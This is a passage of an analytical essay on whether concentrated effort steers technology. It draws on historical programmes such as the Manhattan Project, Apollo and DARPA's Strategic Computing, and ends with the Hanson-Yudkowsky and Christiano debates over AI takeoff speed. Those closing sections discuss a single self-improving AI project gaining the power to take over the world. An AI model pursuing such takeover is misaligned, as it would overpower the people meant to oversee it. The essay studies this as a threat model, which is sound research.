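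Mariana Mazzucato gives the leading role to governments. She argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that they take risks at stages that private investors avoid, and so create markets as well as repair them. Her favourite example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning and touch screens, all of which benefited from public money. Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi reply that funding a component is different from planning the final product. The Pentagon wanted satellite positioning for military purposes, and no official had a smartphone in mind. Mazzucato also chose successes, so her cases can't show how often public bets fail. Her argument is stronger on whether and when technologies appear than on who chose their final form. A forecaster who accepted it would worry about cuts to public research on unproven approaches to AI, but much less about cuts to research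 on approaches that already attract investors.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson add politics to the theory of directed technical change. They think the direction of technology often reflects the vision of people with enough status to persuade others. They cite British industrialisation, which they say did little for most workers' wages for decades. In their account, the gains spread only after workers gained political power and technology created new tasks for them. They argue that AI companies have chosen to focus on automation and surveillance, and could instead focus on tools that make workers more useful.

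Steering technical change is difficult because people rarely know in advance which inventions will help workers. The computer eliminated typing jobs and created occupations that nobody had planned. Acemoglu and Johnson's claim is also much more about the direction of technical change than its speed. If they are right, AI could keep improving on tests while doing less for wages and output than people hoped, and new laws or stronger unions could change those effects without slowing AI research.

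In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes a more radical argument about AI in particular. He believes the prediction of AGI draws money and researchers away from other approaches, leaving fewer alternatives to the future it describes. He also notes that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. Belief didn't make those earlier predictions come true, which suggests a limit to his argument, since funding can decide which methods people try but can't guarantee that they work. However, none of the earlier predictions attracted money on the present scale.

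### Competition chooses among the choices

Critics of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, accepted this in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". He said that many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

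Choices about technology can be real and yet make little difference in the end. A historian who follows one invention from week to week will see people hesitate and disagree, while one who compares societies over centuries will mostly see what survived. Noble's account of machine tools and Heilbroner's account of a sequence of technical development can therefore both be accurate, at different scales.

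The best systematic evidence comes from Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that leaders promote new technology because they fear that other countries will attack or coerce them. Over two centuries of data, countries adopted technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated. But as Milner and Solstad point out, most countries use technology that was invented elsewhere, so their evidence is about how technology spreads, and much less about whether competition leads to the invention of new technology.

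Competition also takes time to work, though less when the advantage is larger. If one of two equal-sized economies adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2% to 3% a year, it will be about 2.7 times as large as the other after a century. If the technology raises growth to 12%, the gap becomes almost as wide in a decade. A society could decline the first technology for generations but would find it very hard to decline the second. So if the forecasts of explosive growth are correct, governments will have much less freedom to refuse AI than they would if it were an ordinary useful tool. Military advantages can matter before the economic gap opens.

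On Dafoe's view, a forecaster can extend a broad trend in AI as long as several rivals remain and greater capability still gives them an edge. Competitive pressure would ease if one country or company won outright, or if rivals agreed to hold back and could verify compliance. Verification matters because states can cheat. Most have renounced biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme after signing the treaty.

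### Is it really an argument about history?

Fisher and Severini think the dispute over AI is mainly about history. They accept that some questions are technical, such as whether current methods will run out of resources, but think people disagree more fundamentally about whether a machine can be intelligent, how much of history is relevant, and how fast innovation will proceed.

The question about intelligence matters less than Fisher and Severini suggest, because definitions of transformative AI depend only on what it does. Their point about which stretch of history is relevant is much stronger. Extrapolating from the past century gives steady growth, while extrapolating from Roodman's longer record gives an explosion, and more data from either period wouldn't settle which is the better guide to an economy with AI. Fisher and Severini also suspect that expert surveys pass on such assumptions.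 Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on polls in which about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

Fisher and Severini's own examples weaken their case on the pace of innovation. Theodore Modis, who believes that technologies follow S-curves, has argued with Ray Kurzweil for years, and Fisher and Severini attribute the disagreement to the curve each man fits rather than to prior beliefs about history. Such curves yield predictions that can be proved wrong. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72% of the population, but it has since reached about 92% in the United States.

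The survey by Karger and colleagues partly supports Fisher and Severini's claim, since the economists appealed to past growth. But the main disagreement, over what very capable AI would do to the economy, is also about bottlenecks and the speed of automation, which researchers can measure as AI spreads. Forecasters have also changed their dates as AI improved, so their views of history did not fix their conclusions.

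It is harder to find evidence about who steers technology while money and talent keep flowing into AI, because all these theories then predict further progress. Even if one leading laboratory left the field, we would learn little, since determinists, market economists and Dafoe would all expect others to take its place. A fall in private spending everywhere would be more informative. Acemoglu's model of directed technical change implies that researchers would move to more profitable work. Dafoe's argument implies that governments would fund AI themselves, provided it still offered a military advantage. A determinist like Heilbroner would expect the same inventions in the same order, but could not say how much later they would arrive.

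## What has concentrated effort achieved when it was tried?

Cases in which a government or an industry chose a goal and paid for it offer a test of these theories. The test requires judging what would have happened without the effort, which nobody can observe, and some of the available estimates are little more than informed guesses.

### The Manhattan Project

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists soon realised that a bomb might be possible. The United States built one through the Manhattan Project, which ran from 1942 to 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 prices. The original estimate was about $148 million, and Vannevar Bush, who organised American wartime research, gave President Roosevelt a guess of $400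 million. Secrecy hid the overruns from most of Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*.

The Manhattan Project spent much of its money on finishing sooner. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) describes how the project's leaders, whenever they had several methods, pursued all of them at once. They produced enriched uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington State, without knowing which would be ready first. If three methods each have an independent 50% chance of working, trying all three instead of one raises the chance of success to 87.5%, at roughly three times the cost.

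Other countries later built bombs for far less. Windows on Theory takes this as an example of a general rule that the cost of a given advance falls exponentially over time. If the cost halves every *D* years, then:

cost of reaching a goal *k* years early = later cost × 2^(k/D)

If *D* is two years, arriving four years early costs four times as much, and arriving twenty years early costs about a thousand times as much. Extra spending can therefore bring a technology forward by a few years, but rarely by a few decades. The atomic bomb is imperfect evidence for this rule, because later bombs were cheaper for reasons besides the passage of time. After Hiroshima, everybody knew that a bomb would work, and the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project.

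*Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* estimates that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. That seems reasonable, given that the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952, though both had learned from the Americans. The physicist Herbert York similarly thought that if President Truman had not ordered a hydrogen bomb in 1950, a Soviet test in 1953 would have set off an American crash programme, and an experiment carried out in 1951 would have been delayed until late 1954.

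Germany, the rival that had worried American scientists, decided against a full-scale programme in 1942. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that a uranium bomb was technically and economically out of reach for Germany. Ord (2022) gives many other examples of countries that failed to meet the scientific, engineering or political requirements. These cases qualify Dafoe's claim that competition forces technology forward. It does so only if rivals believe that a weapon is feasible in time to matter, which the German leadership did not believe in 1942.

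The project may also have changed the direction of nuclear technology. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that putting the military first sped up nuclear science but limited the spread of nuclear electricity, which would otherwise have come later but been more widely used. The essay describes this as speculation.

### Apollo

President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, and astronauts landed in July 1969. The Apollo programme cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 prices, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* At its peak it took 0.4% of American GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project.

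Without that decision, people would probably not have reached the Moon for decades. The Soviet attempt failed, and no other country has landed anyone since. The six landings took place in less than three and a half years, the last in December 1972. Anyone who had extended that rate would have expected about eighty more landings by now, but there have been none. Spending on the program peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing.

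Artemis, the current American programme, gets much less money than Apollo did. Dreier (2026) projects in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that it will have cost roughly $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo at the same point. Technology has improved for half a century since Apollo, but this has not made up for the weaker commitment.

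Apollo supports the theories of control better than the atomic bomb does. Several states wanted nuclear weapons, so if one country had delayed, the others would have kept working on them. Hardly anyone had a reason to pay for Moon landings once the United States had won the race.

### Wider effects of wartime and space research

Large programmes can also affect technology beyond their own goals. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Bush led, spent more than $9 billion in 2022 prices on projects including radar, penicillin and early computing. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

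Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, compared patenting in clusters that received wartime research funding with patenting in clusters that did not. A cluster was one technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory. Patenting in funded and unfunded clusters had followed parallel trends before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than unfunded ones.

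The gap seems to have lasted because new firms started up or moved in and inventors benefited from having others nearby. Continued government funding and later patents by the wartime contractors don't seem to explain it. Gross and Sampat also compared the United States with Britain and France, to check whether research had merely moved between American counties. In the technologies with the most wartime funding, patenting grew over 50% more in the United States after the war than in the other two countries. The comparison allows for war damage that affected all technologies equally, but not for damage that hit British and French electronics especially hard.

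A gap of 40 to 50% after 25 years means that patenting grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster in a limited set of places and fields. The effort changed where and what Americans invented, but its effect would be hard to see in a chart of national output.

The space programme had weaker effects. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) wanted to compare places suited to space work with places that weren't, without relying on NASA's choices of contractor. They took declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology and searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. They used the matches to identify which industries in which counties already had the relevant skills when the space race began.

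Those industries grew by about 35 to 50%, according to *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025). But other industries in the same counties didn't benefit, and productivity had hardly risen even by 1992. Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge.

*Moonshot* estimates that each dollar of NASA spending produced about $0.30 of extra output. That number is uncertain, since a draft (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) put it at $1.60, about the same as for ordinary government spending. Both versions found no sign of productivity gains spreading to other firms, a result that matters more for long-run growth. However, the data cover only manufacturing and leave out research NASA paid for at universities and in its own centres.

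The two studies don't contradict each other, because patents can rise without measurably affecting productivity. The programmes also differed. The wartime office worked on many problems at once and linked researchers with manufacturers and the people who would use the equipment. Gross and Sampat doubt that its results would carry over directly to today's larger and more global research system.

### A timetable for Moore's law

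Concentrated effort can also keep an existing trend going. Gordon Moore's original graph showed how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). In the 1990s, American chipmakers turned his forecast into a shared timetable. Their roadmap became international later that decade and continued until 2016. For each coming generation of chips, it specified how small the features should be and the lenses, chemicals and testing equipment that suppliers would have to provide.

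A roadmap is useful because a new generation needs all these things at once. Suppose it depends on five suppliers, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all five are ready on time is 33%. If a common timetable raises each supplier's chance to 95%, the combined chance rises to 77%.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that this kind of trend is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Firms that expect their rivals to keep up with Moore's law spend whatever they must to keep up too, and their spending keeps the law true. Mollick (2006) quotes MacKenzie's complaint that researchers had treated the pattern as natural and hardly studied its causes. Mollick's own history stresses foreign competition as the reason the law became entrenched in the industry. Moore came to agree that his law did more than describe the industry's progress, and in Bits&Chips' *Gordon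 Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, he calls it something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry".

Events in the late 1990s fit MacKenzie's argument. The roadmap projected a new generation of chips every three years. Firms treated its dates as targets to beat, and the interval shrank to about two years.

But Moore's law had already held for a quarter of a century before anyone published a roadmap, so chips would almost certainly have kept improving without one. The industry could also afford the research because demand for chips kept growing. And shared expectations didn't overcome physical limits. The 2001 roadmap projected processors running at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010, but they stalled at 3 to 4 gigahertz because faster chips overheated.

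A self-fulfilling trend can also become more expensive to sustain, as Bloom and colleagues' figures on chip researchers showed. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips around 2000, and only three do now, so the trend now depends more on the decisions of a few companies.

### Two programmes to build thinking machines

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason. The project cost ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, over ten years and had a staff of around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). They designed machines that would use many processors in parallel to draw logical conclusions from stored facts.

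When the project ended, the ministry admitted that it had not produced computers that solved problems the way people do, Tech Monitor reported. Most of the companies involved built a single prototype and never put it into production. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics who had once called the project reckless now attacked it for missing its grand goals, according to a New York Times story reprinted by San José State University.

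The project's defenders judge it by other standards. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say that it was meant to do basic research to benefit the whole world and never aimed for commercial success. Tokyo Weekender lists 382 patents and 100 free software packages, and reports that a committee credited the project with great advances in parallel processing. These were real achievements, but none was a machine that could reason like a person.

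The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme with three military applications: an assistant for pilots, software to manage naval battles, and a robotic army vehicle. The programme aimed to build a computer that would perform ten billion instructions a second to "see, hear, speak, and think like a human" (Roland and Shiman, 2002, *Strategic Computing*).

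The applications were partly a way to raise money. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won support in Washington by promising specific products. His colleague Robert Kahn thought research was too uncertain for that. Kahn was right about the uncertainty, since by the late 1980s the programme was clearly going to fall short.

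Each programme cost about 0.002% of its country's GDP a year, roughly 1/200 of the share spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. But the rule about falling costs suggests that more money would not have been enough. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a budget 200 times as large buys as much computing as the original budget would buy about 15 years later.

Hardware was also a problem. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* describes a lack of cheap computing power as one of the main worries of DARPA's researchers. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, cost roughly $5 million in computing to train. If computing costs had halved every two years, the same training would have cost about $58 billion in 1993, nearly sixty times Strategic Computing's entire budget. Costs fell faster than that, so the true figure would be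 higher.

Other parts of AI needed less computing power. A computer with the speed DARPA wanted could have trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in 2012, in about a year and a half. But researchers had neither the design nor the million labelled photographs used to train it. Both programmes had relied mainly on rules and logic written by people, although an effective method for training neural networks became widely known in 1986.

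So the programmes lacked money, hardware and ideas, and more money could have supplied only some of the missing hardware and ideas. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, similarly concludes that many of the goals were premature. DARPA returned to robotic vehicles in the 2000s with a series of prize races, which did lead to self-driving cars. Strategic Computing trained researchers and paid for early parallel computers, but today's AI would probably have arrived at about the same time without it.

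### The Soviet economy

The Soviet Union directed a whole economy, which for a time grew very fast, at 5.7% a year in the 1950s by Western estimates. In the 1961 edition of his famous economics textbook, Paul Samuelson put Soviet output at about half the American level and predicted that it would overtake the United States between 1984 and 1997, as Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) recounts.

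The calculation behind this kind of forecast is short. If *r* is Soviet output as a share of American output:

years to overtake = ln(1/*r*) / difference in growth rates

With *r* at one half, Samuelson's dates imply that the Soviet economy would grow 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster than the American one. In 1961, the predicted overtaking dates were 23 to 36 years away. In the 1980 edition, they were 2002 and 2012, still 22 to 32 years away. Roodman's explosion date similarly moves later when he adds newer data.

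*Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) found that textbooks reported faster growth in the Soviet Union than in the United States, yet kept the ratio of their outputs constant for two decades. If the growth gap had been real, Soviet output would have risen from 50% of the American level in 1961 to between 73% and 88% in 1980. *Samuelson Et Al. Goofed on Soviet Union Because of Their Models* (Consulting by RPM, 2010) reports that Campbell McConnell's bestselling textbook put Soviet output at half the American level in both 1963 and 1990. Other Western estimates showed Soviet output rising from about 40% of the American level in 1955 to 60% in 1977, before Soviet growth fell to 2% a year in the early 1980s.

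Levy and Peart blame the textbooks' optimism partly on the assumption that the Soviet economy used its resources efficiently. Brad De Long has defended the forecast as a reasonable use of standard growth theory. Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* attacks his defence point by point. As De Long reconstructs the reasoning, Soviet technology lagged behind American technology but the gap wasn't widening, so a country that invested much more would eventually pull ahead. But in Solow's model heavier investment raises growth only for a while, so even economists relying on the standard theory had reason to expect a slowdown.

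Economists still disagree about why Soviet growth declined. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world, given how much the country invested in equipment and education. It argued that machines were a poor substitute for workers, so each additional machine added less to output than the one before.

Suppose the earlier formula for weak links has an elasticity of 0.5, capital and labour start with equal weights, and the workforce stays the same size. Quadrupling the capital raises output by 60%, and quadrupling it again raises output by only another 18%. If machines could replace workers more easily, with an elasticity of 1, each quadrupling would double output.

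In his 2008 paper *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare found an error in Easterly and Fischer's statistics and reported that correcting it substantially changed the results. The rival explanation is that productivity growth itself declined because planning was rigid and the state always rescued failing firms. Some growth accounts fit this view, putting Soviet total factor productivity growth at 2.8% a year in the 1950s and below zero in the 1980s. The economic historian Robert Allen blames the planners' goals, which he thinks became misguided under Leonid Brezhnev.

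Whichever explanation is right, Soviet growth slowed while leaders still wanted growth and kept investing heavily. This shows that a trend can end even while the commitment behind it lasts, whereas Apollo ended when the commitment behind it weakened.

### Technologies people held back

Some technologies have stalled even though people had strong reasons to pursue them. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists possible examples, including nuclear power, human cloning and human germline editing, which makes genetic changes that pass to later generations. It also lists a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

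Critics object that cost or difficulty explains many of these cases. Electric cars, for instance, may just have needed better batteries. Grace herself accepts that countries might have given up some types of weapon because they weren't very useful.

Nuclear power is the most disputed case. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about a thousand American reactors by 2000, but there were 104. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred orders. One explanation is that public opposition and stricter safety rules made reactors slow and expensive to build. Another is that electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis while interest rates rose, which made large power stations a bad investment. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 can't have started the decline, because cancellations had begun before it.

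France built more than fifty reactors over the same decades, because its government wanted to depend less on imported oil. Nuclear power was therefore feasible for a determined state. But construction costs rose in France too, so American regulation can't be the whole explanation. Choice and cost are also hard to separate, because safety rules are a choice that raises costs.

Human germline editing allows a cleaner test of whether difficulty is the only obstacle. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The births showed that the editing could work, but no country rushed to compete. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and most countries that have a policy on the practice forbid it.

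However, refraining from editing embryos has meant giving up little so far, because couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead, and editing can cause unintended mutations. The restraint may also be temporary, since at least one American start-up raised money in 2025 to study embryo editing. A shorter pause began in 1974, when geneticists placed a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA. They resumed the work under new safety rules within about two years, so the moratorium slowed the work and changed its conditions but did not prevent it.

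AI Impacts has looked for cases of restraint where more was at stake. Its *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* covers nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and medical trials that infect volunteers, and estimates the value at stake as hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value of geoengineering alone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

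Any single decision-maker is less tempted than those totals suggest. A country with a tenth of the world economy might get about a tenth of the benefit of a cooler planet but would take all the blame if something went wrong. Restraint is harder when one company or state can keep most of the gains, as with a weapon or a profitable product.

### Remembered successes

People who propose large programmes usually compare them with ones that worked. In 1971 President Nixon called for the kind of effort against cancer that had split the atom and reached the Moon. Cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* agrees with the historian Alex Wellerstein that politicians and scientists invoke the Manhattan Project far too often.

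Such selective memory can make success seem much more likely than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 programmes succeed, and people remember 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. They will remember 18 successes and 16 failures, so a success rate of 20% will look like 53%.

Programmes that never started are even easier to overlook. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that the usual argument for expecting a state crash programme in AI applies equally to other technologies that never got one.

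The Congressional Research Service contrasted energy research with two successes, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. After the oil crisis of 1973, the American government spent $118 billion in 2008 prices on energy technology over 35 years, nearly as much as those two projects combined. But it wanted energy that was cheap, clean and secure, and these goals sometimes conflicted. The resulting technologies also had to sell in a market. A program to make synthetic fuels ended in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again.

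The table compares five programmes. Spending is an average for the two AI programmes and the peak-year figure for the other three. The final column is a rough judgement.

| Programme | Yearly spending, share of GDP | Main customer | Basic method known at the start? | Goal reached? | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | Government | Yes | Yes | A bomb several years later |
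| Apollo | 0.4% | Government | Yes | Yes | No landing for decades |
| Fifth Generation | 0.002% | Private firms | No | No | Similar progress in AI |
| Strategic Computing | 0.002% | Government | No | Mostly no | Similar progress in AI |
| US energy research | 0.1% | Private firms | Partly | Partly | Unclear |

A government customer and a concrete goal helped the bomb and Apollo, but Strategic Computing had both and still fell short. It seems to have mattered more whether people already knew, at least in outline, how the technology would work. By 1942 physicists understood how a chain reaction could produce an explosion, and in 1961 engineers knew that a large enough rocket could reach the Moon. They could divide the enormous problems that remained and try several solutions to each. In 1983 nobody could have listed the parts that a thinking machine would need.

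Five well-known programmes are too few to establish a rule, and the two that lacked a known method were also by far the smallest. It is also easier to tell in hindsight whether a method was known. DARPA's planners also believed they had a workable design, and they could have found out that they didn't only by trying to build it.

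## Would the change come from the whole economy or from one project?

The Manhattan Project gave one country a new weapon four years before any other country had it. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI project could gain a far larger lead. Hanson argued from growth history that the gains from advanced AI would spread across the economy, even if they came very fast. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself would not follow past growth patterns, and that one project might become able to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a rapid rise in one AI's abilities as it improves itself.

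Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. But they disagreed about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Hanson's case from past transitions

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding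 in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky was astonished by the comparison, because tools like the mouse don't redesign their users' minds.

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson compares three earlier jumps in growth, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and finds that each spread its gains more equally than the one before. He thinks all three came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. He calls this a useful but weak guide to the next jump. Growth has jumped only three times in a few million years, though dozens of influences on it have come and gone. He therefore doubts that one more influence, such as an AI's ability to change its own design, would cause another jump. He also prefers concepts that economists have tested on many cases to ones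 that Yudkowsky devised himself.

Hanson still expected a fast transition. Under his account of growth modes, the next economy would double every week to month, after a changeover of a few years at most. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

His expectation of such fast growth weakens his argument about equality. A leader's advantage depends on how long followers take to reach its present level, compared with how fast everyone is growing:

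leader's advantage = 2^(followers' delay / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Followers' delay | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 58 years (British output per person after 1830) | 50 years | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 6 months | 64 times |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 times |
| 2 weeks | 6 months | about 8,000 times |

Britain's neighbours could take decades to copy its industry without falling very far behind. In an economy that doubled every month, a project six months ahead would be 64 times as productive as its nearest rival. Gains would spread as widely as they did in the industrial era only if copying sped up about as much as growth.

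### Yudkowsky's case against the curves

Yudkowsky accepted that the record of similar cases is the best guide when the same causes are at work, but he thought it fails when the causes change. Moore's law, for example, describes what human engineers achieved with brains that all run at about the same speed. In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he imagined minds that think a million times faster, so that a year of thought takes 31 seconds. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him asking whether such minds would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips.

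If thinking were the only thing that took time, they would need 47 seconds. But making and testing chips also takes time. If that takes nine of the eighteen months, even infinitely fast thought would only cut the interval to nine months. So the example is a good reason to expect the old curve to change, but we can't work out from it by how much.

Yudkowsky argued more broadly that the human brain's design, which came from natural selection, has stayed fixed throughout economic history. Brains produced farming, science and industry, but none of these has redesigned the brain. An AI that improved its own design would also become better at making further improvements. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it.

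A simple model shows why Yudkowsky expected extreme results. Suppose each improvement lets the AI find another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the improvements shrink, and their total is the first gain divided by (1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.5, that is only twice the first gain. If *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. Yudkowsky thought *r* was unlikely to stay close enough to 1 for progress to look steady, so a self-improving AI should either stall or explode. Early programs stalled. Eurisko, for example, rewrote some of its own rules, improved a little and then ran out of useful changes.

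Progress could still be gradual with *r* above 1 if each round takes long enough. If *r* is 1.2 and every round needs a six-month training run, the gain per round takes almost two years to double.

Hanson replied that economies already contain many activities that speed each other up, and that these loops usually add up to exponential growth because other factors hold them back. He estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world. Doing this within a week, as he understood Yudkowsky to be suggesting, would mean doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky answered that much of the growth would come before or after the fastest phase, and that his argument would work just as well if the rise took two years. Growing by twenty orders of magnitude in two years would mean doubling every 11 days, which is within the range that Hanson expected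 for the whole economy. Their disagreement about speed was therefore smaller than it looked, and Hanson himself thought the main disagreement was over whether growth would stay in one place.

### Do the improvements run out?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has properly supported the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is why most accounts of an explosion assume hyperbolic growth. World population once grew hyperbolically, but its growth later slowed.

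Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He sees no reason why AI research should be an exception.

Growth could still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, if better AI adds research effort quickly enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that 1% more research effort supports 0.32% better technology, which makes *r* about 0.32 for an AI that can improve its software but can't get more computers. A first gain of 1% then leads to another of 0.32%, then 0.10%, and so on, for a total of about 1.5%. If AI and robots could also build more computers and robots, *r* would rise to 1.32 and growth would accelerate.

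On these figures, self-improvement inside one computer slows down, while the same technology improves faster and faster in an economy that keeps building machines. This supports Thorstad against Yudkowsky, but it also supports Hanson's view that the transition would be fast and broad. Thorstad separates the hypothesis he attacks from weaker economic claims, which he thinks deserve serious consideration.

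The estimate of 0.32 comes from the whole American economy, and AI software may be easier to improve. Yudkowsky would also object to measuring intelligence as a quantity of research effort. In 2008 he pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person.

Thorstad's other main point is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary a claim is depends on what it predicts will grow. Counting past growth modes gave about a one-in-five chance that the economy's growth rate will jump by 2100, which isn't especially low. No similar record exists for the intelligence of a single machine, so his demand for stronger evidence is fairer when the claim is about one machine.

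### What would keep the gains in one place?

Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to transfer what one AI had learned to another. In 2008 researchers were trying many incompatible designs, and they rarely reused what one program had learned in another. He expected even two AIs with the same code to store the idea of an apple differently if each had learned it separately. An improvement would then mostly help the AI that made it.

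Hanson expected AI developers to settle on common standards, as developers of other technologies had, and to trade knowledge and parts. He also doubted that a few deep insights could put one team far ahead. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, but he thought that was nowhere near enough for it to take over the world.

The two men also relied on different meanings of intelligence. The word can mean an individual's mental abilities or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. No individual, however clever, can build a skyscraper or send a spacecraft to the Moon alone, because doing so takes tools, factories and the knowledge of thousands of specialists. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, while what people can do together has grown enormously.

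If individual ability mainly limits progress, a project that builds a better mind has most of what it needs to cause the change. But the project still depends on other people's mines, power stations and chip factories if the limit is collective ability. In the strongest version of the collective view, growth could continue at about its present rate even after machines surpassed people at every mental task. Hanson's view was between the two, as he expected very fast growth but thought it would involve many firms.

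History shows how far tools and institutions can develop while the human brain stays the same. Nobody has seen what happens when brains improve as well, so this history doesn't settle whether the change would come from the whole economy or from one project. Ability depends on both the brain and its surroundings, since a chimpanzee raised among human tools and teachers would not become an engineer, and neither would a person raised without them.

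### Christiano's test

Hanson had expected computer copies of human brains to arrive before AI programmed by people. This now looks unlikely, and Paul Christiano has replaced him as the main defender of gradual change. In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano made the dispute testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Those doublings correspond to growth of about 19% and 100% a year.

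His main reason was that a slightly worse version usually comes before any powerful technology, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already be very useful. According to *Takeoff Speeds*, a "slow" takeoff means AI changes the world earlier, since it has large effects before superintelligence exists. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

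Christiano's test measures how suddenly growth speeds up, not whether the gains are concentrated. A smooth hyperbolic curve passes the test. On Roodman's curve, the four-year doubling ends more than five years before the one-year doubling begins. But a sudden jump can fail the test even if thousands of firms take part. If a new sector doubled every month inside an economy that otherwise grew by 3% a year, it would go from 1% of output to half in about seven months, leaving no time for a four-year doubling first. Hanson's next growth mode could therefore count as a fast takeoff.

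Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the test in an online exchange. Yudkowsky's main expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He gave several reasons why AI might hardly affect output before that:

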